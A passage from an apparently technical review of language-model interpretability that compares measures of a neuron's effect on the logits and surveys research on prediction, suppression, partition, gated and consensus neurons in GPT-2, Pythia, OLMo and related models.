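The neuron in the toy model has $D=2$ and $F=0.113$. The two measures divide the change among the pairs very differently:

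| Pair | Squared change in log-odds | Share of $D$ | Share of $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup, glass | 1 | 12.5% | 67% |
| cup, bowl | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| cup, the | 1 | 12.5% | 9% |
| glass, bowl | 1 | 12.5% | 9% |
| glass, the | 4 | 50% | 13% |
| bowl, the | 1 | 12.5% | 1% |

Half of the logit distance comes from *glass* and *the*, the pair whose logits the neuron pushes furthest apart, while two thirds of the Fisher term comes from *cup* and *glass*, the only close competitors to be the next token.

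$F$ approximates the KL divergence $K$ from the original prediction to the new one. Putting the exact log-probability changes into the definition of KL divergence gives $K=L-m$, a form of the identity that Park and colleagues start from. So the first-order rule misplaces the dividing line by exactly $K$. For the toy neuron, $K$ is 0.327 − 0.205 = 0.122, and $F$ is 7% lower.

The approximation gets worse as the change grows. In the evenly split example, $F$ and $K$ are both 0.005 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, but at $\epsilon=1$ they are 0.5 and 0.434. *GIF* (2026) proves that, for the divergence taken in the opposite direction, the error is at most two thirds of the cube of the change's length. This bound is very loose, since for the toy neuron it allows an error of 1.89 on a quantity of about 0.1. For a change of ordinary size, computing $K$ itself is better.

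$F$ is useful because, like $D$, it grows with the square of the change, so the ratio $F/D$ depends only on the direction of the change and the current prediction. Xu uses this ratio to compare directions of the output matrix, which a later section covers. The approximation also extends to earlier layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses it for small steps along a direction in the hidden state, replacing the output matrix with the derivative of the logits through the remaining layers.

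The two measures agree when all tokens are equally likely, because the pair weights are then equal and $F$ is $D/(2V)$. Xu shows that raising the softmax temperature (dividing all the logits by a larger number) brings the token probabilities closer to equal. $D$ is therefore a poor guide mainly when a few tokens have most of the probability, which is common.

### Which measure to report

The right measure depends on the question. The last column gives the values for the toy neuron.

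| Question | Measure | Toy neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens does the neuron push up or down, whatever the text? | Vocabulary effect | (0, 1, 0, −1) |
| Does it favour *glass* over *cup*? | Change in logit difference | +1 |
| How much likelier does it make *glass* here? | Change in probability, with the starting value | +0.227, from 0.237 |
| How much does it change the whole prediction here? | KL divergence $K$ | 0.122 |
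| How far does it move the logits, counting all tokens equally? | Logit distance $D$ | 2 |
| Does it make the prediction better? | Change in loss on the actual next token | +0.327 if *cup*, −0.673 if *glass* |

The loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token $y$, so it changes by $L-\delta_y$. Because $K$ is never negative, it can't show whether a change in the logits lowered the loss. Xu notes that the average change in loss equals $K$ if the next token is drawn from the original prediction.

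Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most for locating the components behind a particular choice. If a model has to choose between the names Mary and John, a component that raises both logits equally has no effect on the measure. But the difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. If the model preferred the wrong answer, damage that pushes the prediction towards uniform can look like an improvement, so the two logits should be checked separately.

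Probability is a bad measure for finding suppression when a token is already unlikely, because its probability can't fall much further. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed this in GPT-2 Small in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They changed a name in each prompt so that the original answer became unlikely, then restored one attention head's output at a time. The answer's probability averaged 0.03 after the name change, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03 on average, and their cutoff for detecting a head was a drop of 0.027. One of the two heads already known to suppress the answer lowered its probability by 0.022, so it was detected using logit difference but not using probability. With a stronger change to the prompts, the answer's probability averaged 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability.

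Without centring, a component that raises every token's logit seems to promote the answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) recommends looking at probabilities as well as logits for this reason, and because different models' logits are often on different scales.

Log-probability is a compromise that suits ranking neurons by their effect on one token. Yu and Ananiadou compared eight scores. For each score, they zeroed the parameters of the ten highest-ranked feed-forward neurons and measured the probability of the correct answer. In Llama-7B, this probability fell from 21.5% to 9.2% when they ranked neurons by the increase in log-probability, to 10.0% by the increase in probability, and to 10.8% by the log-probability from the neuron's output alone, which they compare to direct logit attribution. Ranking by the size of the activation did not lower it (22.9%). The first three scores gave similar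 results, so the choice among them matters less than using the neuron's output weights in some form. But ranking by the increase in probability selected neurons only in layers 23 to 31, while the other two also selected some as early as layer 17. A middle layer can multiply a token's odds several times while the token's probability stays near zero, which changes the log-probability a lot but the probability very little.

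## Sorting neurons into those that promote, suppress or divide the vocabulary

GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, too many for anyone to read each neuron's token list. Gurnee and colleagues summarized each neuron's effect on the vocabulary with three statistics (variance, skew and kurtosis) and used them to sort neurons into classes. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small set of related tokens and leave the rest nearly unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a small set. Partition neurons raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower those of the other.

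### The three statistics

Let $v_t$ be the vocabulary effect on token $t$, and $\mu$ its average over the $V$ tokens. Then

$$\sigma^2=\frac1V\sum_t(v_t-\mu)^2,\qquad \text{skew}=\frac1V\sum_t\left(\frac{v_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3,\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac1V\sum_t\left(\frac{v_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how widely the logit changes spread. Skew is positive when the most extreme changes are increases and negative when they are decreases. Kurtosis is high when a neuron strongly changes the logits of a few tokens and barely changes the rest, because the fourth power lets a few extreme values outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

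A neuron that raises 10 tokens in a 1,000-token vocabulary by 1, and leaves the rest unchanged, has an average effect of 0.01. The 10 tokens are 0.99 above this average and the other 990 are 0.01 below it. The variance is (10 × 0.99² + 990 × 0.01²)/1,000 = 0.0099, so the standard deviation is about 0.0995 and each of the 10 tokens is about 9.95 standard deviations above the average. Cubing that distance for each of the 10 tokens and dividing the sum by 1,000 gives a skew of about 9.8. Using fourth powers instead gives a kurtosis of about 98. The other 990 tokens add almost nothing to either figure. If the neuron lowered the same 10 tokens by 1, the skew would be negative, but its size, the variance and the kurtosis would be the same.

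| Effect on 1,000 tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raised by 1 | 0.0099 | 9.8 | 98 |
| 10 lowered by 1 | 0.0099 | −9.8 | 98 |
| 500 raised by 1, 500 lowered by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 raised by 1, 10 lowered by 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 50 |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

Gurnee and colleagues identify prediction neurons by high kurtosis and positive skew, suppression neurons by high kurtosis and negative skew, and partition neurons by high variance. The type of neuron in the fourth row of the table fits none of these descriptions well. It raises one small set of tokens and lowers another, so it has high kurtosis but no skew.

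Low kurtosis is not a better sign of a partition neuron than high variance. A neuron would have the lowest possible kurtosis, 1, if it raised half the tokens and lowered the other half by the same amount, but real partition neurons don't move every token in a group equally. If the effects in each half are normally distributed around +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the kurtosis is 2.5, which is hard to distinguish from the 3 of a normal distribution.

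Some sources subtract 3 from kurtosis so that a normal distribution scores zero, and others don't. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), covered in a later section, subtracts 3, as does SciPy's kurtosis function by default. On this scale, the first neuron in the table has a kurtosis of 95. Anyone who borrows a threshold from a paper should check which scale it uses.

Shifting every token's value by the same amount doesn't change the variance, skew or kurtosis, so centring the output matrix over the vocabulary has no effect on them. Folding in the final normalization's multipliers does affect them, because it changes tokens by different amounts. Doubling a neuron's output weights quadruples the variance but leaves the skew and kurtosis unchanged.

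### Finding out which tokens a neuron affects

The statistics show that a neuron acts on a small set of tokens, but not which set. For that, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests, each of which marks the tokens with some property, such as containing a digit or being all capitals. They first used the tests on activations and then on vocabulary effects. The score is the share of the variance that disappears when one looks at the marked and unmarked tokens separately:

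$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{unmarked}}+\beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{marked}}}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens that the test marks. For the neuron that raises 10 tokens out of 1,000, a test that marks exactly those 10 scores 1. A test that marks them along with 10 unaffected tokens scores only 0.49, because the marked group is now half raised and half not.

The tests found neurons that act on years, on single-digit numbers and on second-person pronouns. One suppression neuron in GPT-2 Medium lowers the probability of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. One partition neuron makes tokens that begin with a space more likely and those that don't less likely, so it favours starting a new word over continuing the current one.

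The best-known example needs checking before reuse, because one caption in the paper describes a neuron that lowers the probability of integers from 1700 to 2050, while another describes a neuron that raises the logits of the same integers. Both captions could be right, since the paper reports prediction and suppression neurons for the same sets of tokens, including years. The sign of the skew, computed from the model's weights, would show whether a particular neuron promotes or suppresses these tokens.

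A low score can also come from a bad label. In an analysis of GPT-2 Small that compared vocabulary effects with parts of speech, the automatic tagger classed " Viking", "Ring" and "String" as verb forms ending in -ing, so a direction that raised real -ing verbs seemed to miss some of them. The same analysis found a direction that scored well for both past-tense verbs and past participles, which are mostly the same words in English. Telling which of the two it promoted would require looking only at verbs whose two forms differ, such as "began" and "begun".

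### Where in the model they occur

Gurnee and colleagues studied how the classes vary with depth in five GPT-2 Medium models that differ only in their random seeds. For every neuron, they computed the skew and kurtosis of its cosine similarities with the token vectors. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through the 24 layers until the very end, where the balance shifts abruptly to suppression neurons. The pattern is nearly the same in all five models and mostly holds in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

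This led Gurnee and colleagues to amend the claim by Geva and colleagues that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts. In the amended version, the late layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts.

The classes account for only some of the neurons in these layers. Nearly all the "universal" neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 Medium belong to one of them, but universal neurons are rare. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its activations over 100 million tokens of text closely match those of a neuron in each of the other models they compared. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model met their threshold.

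In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) counted prediction and suppression neurons in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. The number of prediction neurons peaks about 85% of the way through the layers and then falls, while suppression neurons are densest in the last few layers. In Phi models, nearly 15% of a layer's neurons can be prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues put these densities at five to eight times those in GPT-2, which implies roughly 2–3% prediction neurons and 3–5% suppression neurons in GPT-2. They don't explain the difference. Their results show that the pattern holds in more models, but they aren't an independent check on the method because they rely on the same statistics as the earlier study.

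### Why suppression neurons fire before the tokens they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is active more often when the next token is a year. They attribute this to the neurons firing when a token from the set is plausible but not certain.

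Suppose, for example, that a year is plausible at 5% of positions, and that the next token is a year at 40% of those positions and 0.1% of the others. A neuron that is active at exactly the plausible positions will be active before 95% of years and only 3% of other tokens. Yet at 60% of the positions where it is active, the next token is not a year.

Lowering the logits of years at those positions can still improve the model. If years come next 40% of the time there but the rest of the model gives them a total probability of 60%, a neuron that lowers all their logits by 0.81 corrects this to 40%. The average loss for predicting whether the next token is a year falls from 0.754 to 0.673. The neuron raises this loss by 0.405 when a year comes next and lowers it by the same amount when one doesn't, so an ablation only on texts where the next token is a year would make the neuron look harmful.

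Many prediction and suppression neurons act on the same set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues take this and the firing pattern as evidence for what they call an ensemble hypothesis, in which each neuron gives a rough estimate of whether, say, a year comes next. If the neurons' errors are partly independent, the sum of their estimates is more accurate than any single estimate. Averaging five equally good estimates with fully independent errors would cut the typical error to 45% of a single estimate's.

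GPT-2's activation function is another reason for the model to have both promoting and suppressing neurons. A GeLU neuron's activation can be large only when it is positive, so the neuron can push each token's logit strongly in only one direction. A model that must sometimes raise the logits of years and sometimes lower them therefore needs separate neurons for each, even if no averaging of errors is involved.

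Gurnee and colleagues list other possible reasons for near-duplicate neurons in general. Weight decay favors spreading a computation over several neurons. Some duplicates may be left over from earlier in training. Others may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues found very few neurons whose weights were literal copies of each other. They took this as support for both the last explanation and the ensemble hypothesis, so it doesn't help to choose between the two.

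Lad and colleagues looked for an ensemble more directly, using the word ending "-ing" in GPT-2 XL. They collected texts in which the next token was "ing" and an equal number in which it was not. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of their inputs, on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons for this ending to distinguish the two kinds of text. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons, as expected if these neurons fire when "-ing" is plausible. Probes on several neurons did better than any probe on one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

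The comparison with the model is weak evidence, because the probe only chooses between two answers while the model picks one token out of 50,257. The gain from combining neurons is more relevant, but it doesn't show that the neurons are estimating the same thing. It would also appear if one neuron responded to verbs that follow "is" and another to verbs that follow "by". Separating these two cases would require checking whether the neurons are active in the same contexts and make independent errors there.

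### Whether the last layers sharpen the prediction

Lad and colleagues fit both classes into a wider account of what a model's layers do. They propose four stages with fuzzy boundaries. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features of the text. After the midpoint, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token, a stage they call prediction ensembling. The last stage, residual sharpening, removes leftover features and narrows down the candidates.

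For part of their evidence, Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and measured the KL divergence between the intermediate prediction and the final one. The divergence hardly falls in the first half of the model, then drops as prediction neurons become common. Around 90% of the way through, prediction neurons become scarcer, but the intermediate prediction keeps approaching the final one, in some models faster than before. They suspect that suppression neurons are responsible.

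This is a correlation across layers, and everything else in those layers also changes with depth, including the attention heads and the many neurons that belong to no class. Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers, and separately whole feed-forward or attention blocks, but that doesn't isolate the effect of the suppression neurons. Isolating it would require ablating only those neurons and checking whether the final prediction becomes less sharp.

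"Sharpening" also doesn't describe every model. In Pythia, the entropy of the intermediate prediction sometimes rises in the final layers. Lad and colleagues point out that suppression can raise or lower entropy, depending on which tokens it suppresses. In the toy model, the earlier ablation lowered the logit of the most likely token, *cup*, by 1 and raised the entropy from 0.948 to 1.173. A neuron that instead lowers the logits of the unlikely tokens *bowl* and *the* by 1 reduces the entropy to 0.773. Negative skew shows that a neuron lowers a small set of tokens, but not whether those tokens are currently the most likely ones.

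Gurnee and colleagues suggested that suppression neurons make the distribution sharper or better calibrated, which allows for both cases. The year example above illustrates calibration. Entropy neurons, covered in a later section, also change the model's confidence, but in this sorting they would stand out only for their very low variance.

### Models that repeat their layers

A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it makes a prediction. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in ordinary and looped models. The looped models tend to follow the same pattern as the ordinary ones, but the neurons' locations depend on the model's design.

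Most of the looped models in the study have a few layers, called the coda, that run once after the repeated block. In these models, the prediction and suppression neurons are mostly in the coda. Ouro, a model from ByteDance, has no coda. All 24 layers of its 1.4-billion-parameter version run four times, so its prediction and suppression neurons have to be in the repeated block.

This creates extra work for Ouro, because the hidden state is already close to a next-token prediction when it goes from the end of one pass to the first layers of the next. Blayney and colleagues found that in later passes, the accuracy of predictions read through the logit lens first falls and then recovers. They interpret this as the early layers converting the hidden state out of its prediction form before the later layers rebuild that form.

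The results suggest that prediction and suppression neurons form just before the output matrix, and not simply at a certain fraction of a model's depth. They also make the vocabulary effect harder to use, because a neuron in Ouro's last layer acts directly on the logits only on the final pass. On earlier passes, its output goes back through the whole stack of layers. A neuron has the same weights on every pass, so the counts can't reflect this difference, and Blayney and colleagues therefore treat them as secondary to measures that depend on the input.

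### What can distort the classes

No natural cutoff separates prediction neurons from neurons of no class. Gurnee and colleagues use a kurtosis of 10 as the cutoff in some of their plots. A neuron that raises one set of tokens equally and has no other effect passes this cutoff if the set is no more than 8.4% of the vocabulary, or about 4,200 tokens in GPT-2. Real neurons also have small, scattered effects on all the other tokens, which lower the kurtosis. Suppose the scattered effects in the 1,000-token vocabulary are normally distributed. A neuron that raises 10 tokens by a further eight standard deviations has a kurtosis of 17. If it raises them by five instead, its kurtosis is 6.7, which is below the cutoff, although the 10 tokens would still be easy to see at the top of a list.

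Neurons that act on a single token are especially easy to miss in a search by kurtosis alone. In GPT-2's vocabulary, raising one token's value by 20 standard deviations gives a kurtosis of only 6.1, because that token is one of 50,257. It therefore makes sense to record the largest and smallest values as well.

The line between partition and suppression neurons is also unclear. About 33,000 of GPT-2's tokens begin with a space. A neuron that raises all of them by 1 and lowers the rest by 1 has a skew of −0.67, because the lowered group is smaller. In the analysis of GPT-2 Small mentioned above, one group of directions had negative skew but low kurtosis, and the analyst could not tell whether they suppressed a set of tokens or divided the vocabulary.

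The baseline for kurtosis can also differ between models. Random output weights give a kurtosis near 3 only if all token vectors are about equally long. If half of them are twice as long as the others, the expected kurtosis is about 4.1, because the effects on tokens with longer vectors are more spread out. Using cosine similarities, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the comparison across layers, removes this problem, but the statistics then no longer describe changes in logits. Computing the same statistics for a few thousand random directions would give a baseline for either version.

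Tied models such as GPT-2 use the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. In such a model, a neuron in an early layer might write something close to the embedding of a year so that later layers can use the fact that the current token is a year. Its vocabulary effect would look like that of a neuron that predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which have separate matrices, to rule out tying as the cause of the pattern they found across layers. Tying is also unlikely to explain the suppression neurons in the last layer, because no later layer uses their output. The class of an individual early neuron in a tied model is much less certain.

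**Undertrained tokens.** Some tokens almost never occur in the training text. Whenever a token is not the correct answer, a training step changes its vector by a small multiple of $-p_t\tilde h$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave it and $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state. A token that is never correct gets only changes of this kind, so the vectors of such tokens tend to move in similar directions. A neuron whose output weights point opposite to this shared direction will lower all of their logits together. In the 1,000-token vocabulary, if 10 undertrained tokens fall by eight standard deviations, the neuron has a kurtosis of 17 and a skew of −2.4, and it counts as a suppression neuron. But the prediction barely changes, because the model already gives these tokens almost no probability. Recomputing the statistics without them shows whether the neuron's class depends on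 them. It also helps to leave out any rows of the output matrix that don't correspond to a token.

**Gated neurons.** In a gated model, the sign of the skew has no fixed meaning, because the sign reversal that Gerstner and Schütze describe flips the skew without changing the neuron's behaviour. The same neuron can therefore count as a prediction neuron or a suppression neuron depending on an arbitrary choice of sign. It may also raise its tokens in one context and lower them in another. These problems affect any count of prediction and suppression neurons in a gated model, including the Llama models that Blayney and colleagues use as ordinary counterparts to several looped models. Variance depends on the length of the output weights, which is also partly arbitrary. Kurtosis depends on neither their sign nor their length, so it can still show that a gated neuron acts on a small set of tokens.

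## Reading a neuron's output together with what activates it

The sign of a gated neuron's activation determines which end of its token list the neuron promotes. To work out how the neuron affects the prediction, one therefore needs to know what activates it, and with which sign, as well as its output weights.

### What sets the sign

Call $w_{gate}\cdot x$ the gate value and $w_{in}\cdot x$ the input value. The activation is the Swish of the first multiplied by the second, and either can be positive or negative, which gives four cases. For the toy neuron with vocabulary effect (0, 1, 0, −1) and a normalization scale of 1, they look like this:

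| Gate value | Input value | Activation | Logit of *glass* | Logit of *the* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | +5.28 | −5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | −5.28 | +5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | −0.81 | +0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | +0.81 | −0.81 |

Swish never falls below about −0.28, so the activation is usually small when the gate value is negative, but it can still matter. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that models did much worse on tests of grammar after negative inputs to the nonlinearity were set to zero in a small set of neurons that separate similar inputs. Doing the same to many more neurons outside this set left grammar largely intact.

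A neuron's positive and negative activations can also have unrelated triggers. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* describes a neuron that activates positively on code and formal text about negation (up to 2.76), where it promotes words like "negative" and "positive". It activates negatively, and more strongly, on phrases about time such as "it wasn't until 1817" (−4.53), so a single label would be wrong for one of its two uses.

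### Comparing input weights with output weights

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by $\cos(w_{in},w_{out})$, the cosine similarity between their input and output weights, and by the same measure for the gate and output weights. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. For the gate they ignore the sign, which is as arbitrary as the sign of the output weights. This gives six classes:

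| $\cos(w_{in},w_{out})$ | Gate weights aligned with or opposite to output weights | Gate weights roughly orthogonal to output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

To see what the classes mean, suppose $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ are both the unit vector $u$, which points towards the token *review*. Let $a=u\cdot x$ be how far the hidden state already points that way, and $g$ the gate value. The neuron adds $\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,a\,u$. Leaving normalization aside, this changes $a$ to

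$$a\,(1+\mathrm{Swish}(g)).$$

If the gate responds to something else, such as whether a verb should come next, the neuron performs conditional enrichment. When the gate is open, the neuron makes *review* more likely if the hidden state already favoured it and less likely if it disfavoured it. With $w_{out}=-u$, the factor becomes $1-\mathrm{Swish}(g)$, and the neuron is a conditional depletion neuron, which counteracts the hidden state's existing tendency for or against *review*.

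In plain enrichment, the gate weights also point along $u$. The activation is then $\mathrm{Swish}(a)\,a$, which is never negative because Swish has the same sign as its input. The neuron therefore always raises *review*, while a plain depletion neuron, with $w_{out}=-u$, always lowers it. So the token list means the same thing in every context only when the gate and input weights are nearly parallel (or nearly opposite, which reverses the list). Gerstner and Schütze found that these weights are close to orthogonal in most neurons.

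A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and the size and sign of its output depend on the input value. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that neither set of input weights responds to.

Near-orthogonal gate and input weights can still respond to the same token. In the toy model, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with the vector of *cup*, (1, 1). A neuron with these as its gate and input weights has a strong positive activation only if both coordinates of its input are positive. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it makes detection more precise, which might explain why conditional enrichment is much more common than plain enrichment.

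### How the classes change with depth

Gerstner and Schütze applied the method to 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters: two Gemma-2 models, four Llamas, two OLMos, two Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. In every model, the median of $\cos(w_{in},w_{out})$ is positive in the early layers and negative at the end.

In Llama-3.2-3B, which is typical, a quarter of the neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In layers 7 to 11, about half of the neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class. The last layers have few such neurons, and those are often proportional change or depletion neurons. Some models differ from this pattern. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons, and in OLMo-1B, 17% of the neurons in layer 9 (of 16) are conditional depletion neurons.

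The cutoff of 0.5 hides some of the pattern. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the size of OLMo-7B's hidden state, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a neuron with a cosine of 0.3 is far outside the random range although it counts as "orthogonal". Plots of individual neurons show no cluster around zero, and many of the orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters centred above or below it. Very few neurons have a cosine close to 1, so even enrichment neurons add something related to what they respond to rather than simply amplifying it.

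Gerstner and Schütze connect this to the stages that Lad and colleagues proposed. Enrichment neurons would build features in the early-middle layers, and depletion neurons would remove leftovers at the end. The two researchers had not tested this hypothesis by ablation, and the weights alone aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

### Two neurons from OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze also examined six neurons closely, one per class, by looking at each neuron's weights together with the texts that activated it most strongly in a 20-million-token sample of OLMo's training data. All six act on a small set of tokens and sit in the last four of 32 layers. Gerstner and Schütze chose them partly because they were easy to interpret, so they are weak evidence of how interpretable an ordinary neuron is.

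**Neuron 10972 in layer 30** promotes *when* at its largest activations, even though the word is at the very bottom of its list. Those activations are negative (−6.14, compared with 2.67 on the positive side), which reverses the effect of the output weights. The gate weights have a cosine of 0.58 with the output weights, so the gate opens when the hidden state points away from *when*. The input value is negative when words like "timing" and "dates" are likely. The neuron therefore promotes *when* if the topic is time and the model isn't already predicting the word.

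Its strongest negative activation is on "at" in the odd text "puts you on multiple webpages at", which continues "as soon as". Many of the other strong negative activations are also on "at", where "at once" would fit. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the training data contains machine-made paraphrases in which synonyms replaced "once", and they found one such text with "at when". This use of the neuron would be hard to guess from its output weights alone.

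This neuron is classified as a proportional change neuron because its $\cos(w_{in},w_{out})$ is −0.42. With a cutoff of 0.4, it would be a depletion neuron. Another of the six is within 0.001 of being classified as plain depletion.

**Neuron 9634 in layer 31**, the last layer, is harder to interpret. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) re-examined it with *GLUScope*, a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the four sign cases. The tool lists the output weights as pointing towards *again*, while the 2025 paper has them pointing away from it. Both are correct because the input weights also have opposite signs in the two versions. In the tool's version, the gate and input weights both point away from *again*, with a cosine of 0.72 between them.

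| Gate value | Input value | Share of tokens | Effect on *again* | Typical contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | 67.7% | Lowers | The next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| − | − | 17.3% | Raises, weakly | *Again* is plausible, as after "once" |
| + | + | 15% together with the next row | Raises | No clear pattern |
| − | + | See above | Lowers, weakly | No clear pattern |

The gate and input values have the same sign for at most a third of tokens. The cosine between their weights is 0.72, so the signs would agree for about 75% of tokens if hidden states pointed in random directions. The mismatch matters because the 2025 paper used the sign of this cosine, multiplied by the skew, to distinguish prediction neurons from suppression neurons in gated models. That rule classifies this neuron as a prediction neuron for *again*, yet the neuron lowers *again* at more than two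 thirds of positions. Gerstner and Schütze had warned that the rule was not very trustworthy.

The case where both values are negative is the easiest to interpret, but it is also one of the weakest. Its activation never exceeds 1.58, while activations overall range from −5.12 to 3.48. A search for the strongest positive and negative examples would therefore miss the contexts where the neuron helps predict "once again". In those contexts, a "depletion" neuron reinforces a token that the model already favours, so the neuron's class doesn't determine its role in every text.

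### Neurons that write against the current token

Before this work on gated models, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (*Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2023) found a related pattern in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so a neuron's activation is never negative and its token list can be read in only one way.

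Voita and colleagues looked for neurons in the first half of each model that respond to one to five particular tokens. Such a neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time those tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model has 5,351 of these token detectors. In over 80% of them, the neuron's output weights point away from the tokens that trigger it.

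One detector in the 66-billion-parameter model is active on "weather". It promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and suppresses "weather". Another is active on "school", promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses the forms of "school".

The hidden state begins as the current token's embedding, and in a model with tied embeddings that vector favours predicting the same token again. Suppose the toy model has tied embeddings and the current token is *cup*. The hidden state starts as (1, 1), the vector of *cup*, which gives *cup* a probability of 0.644 of coming next. If *cup* activates a neuron that adds (−0.5, −0.5), and the normalization scale stays at 1, the logits become (1, 0.5, 0, −0.5) and the probability of *cup* falls to 0.455. In a real model, reducing the current token's share of the hidden state increases the relative effect of what other components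 have added to predict the next token.

By chance, about half of all neurons would point away from their trigger, so 80% is a clear tendency but not a rule. The triggers are not always at the very bottom of the list. These neurons are in early layers, and later layers may change the neurons' output before it reaches the logits.

Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights are mostly in GPT-2's earlier layers, which fits the OPT result. Gerstner and Schütze found them mostly in later layers in gated models. They take this difference as a sign that gated models work differently inside. The comparison with OPT is loose because Voita and colleagues selected neurons by their activity rather than their weights.

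### The consensus neurons in GPT-2 Small

Output weights alone may not distinguish neurons, even when only one sign of the activation is important. In GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward layer, the output weights of neuron 2123 have a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the average output weights of seven other neurons. Neuron 2123 promotes much the same tokens as those seven, but it is active mainly when they are not.

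Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, found them by running the model on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitting the best linear approximation to the layer. Balogh then compared how often each of the 3,072 neurons is active on tokens where the approximation works well and on tokens where it fails badly. The seven neurons are active on 75–99% of the tokens in the first group and 16–26% in the second. Neuron 2123 is active on 0.4% of the first group and 81% of the second. Balogh calls the seven "consensus neurons" and neuron 2123 the "exception handler".

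Neuron 2123 is active 94.7% of the time when none of the other seven neurons is active, and 0.5% of the time when all seven are. In 1,000 random sets of neurons with similar activity rates, the largest such gap was 53.5 percentage points, and an untrained model shows no gap. Activity rates alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But Balogh picked the eight neurons for their large shifts and the random sets only for their activity rates, so the comparison makes the eight look somewhat more unusual than they are.

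A follow-up, Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, describes what each consensus neuron responds to:

| Neuron | Active on | Label | Examples of what it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.4% of tokens | Clausal continuation | "and", "but", "also" in mid-clause |
| 2361 | 84.1% | Syntactic elaboration | "that", "while", "neither" |
| 2460 | 86.0% | Relational embedding | "an", "into", "per" in prepositional phrases |
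| 2928 | 91.4% | Sequential structure | Ordinal numbers, lists |
| 1831 | 81.0% | Discourse coherence | Phrases that continue a topic |
| 1245 | 85.5% | Argument structure | "leadership", "validity", "one of the" |
| 2600 | 79.2% | Concrete reference | Dollar signs, dates, names |

The labels are the weakest part. Each of these neurons is active on most tokens, so the tokens on which it is inactive are more distinctive. The first paper labelled neuron 2 "general punctuation" and neuron 2460 "content words", which is hard to reconcile with the tokens "an" and "into". Balogh wrote in that paper that the labels came from inspecting the most active tokens and had not been independently validated.

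To test whether the number of active consensus neurons matters for the prediction, Balogh removed the whole layer's output and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Perplexity rose by 43.3% at positions where none of the seven consensus neurons was active and by 10.1% where all seven were, so the number of active neurons predicts how much the layer matters. Zeroing neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so that neuron doesn't control the layer's effect. In the second paper, zeroing neuron 2123 and 19 others linked to it raised perplexity by 2.1%, compared with 16.9% when the whole layer was removed in the first paper, so most of the layer's effect comes from other neurons.

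Balogh also concludes that the layer does harm when five or more consensus neurons are active, because it then lowers the average probability of the correct token (by 0.020 when all seven are active). The rise in perplexity suggests the opposite. For example, if the layer changes the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 at one position and from 0.001 to 0.01 at another, the average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.41, but the average loss improves from 3.51 to 2.41. Since training minimizes loss, I would not call this harm, and skipping the layer at these positions, as Balogh suggests, would probably make the loss worse.

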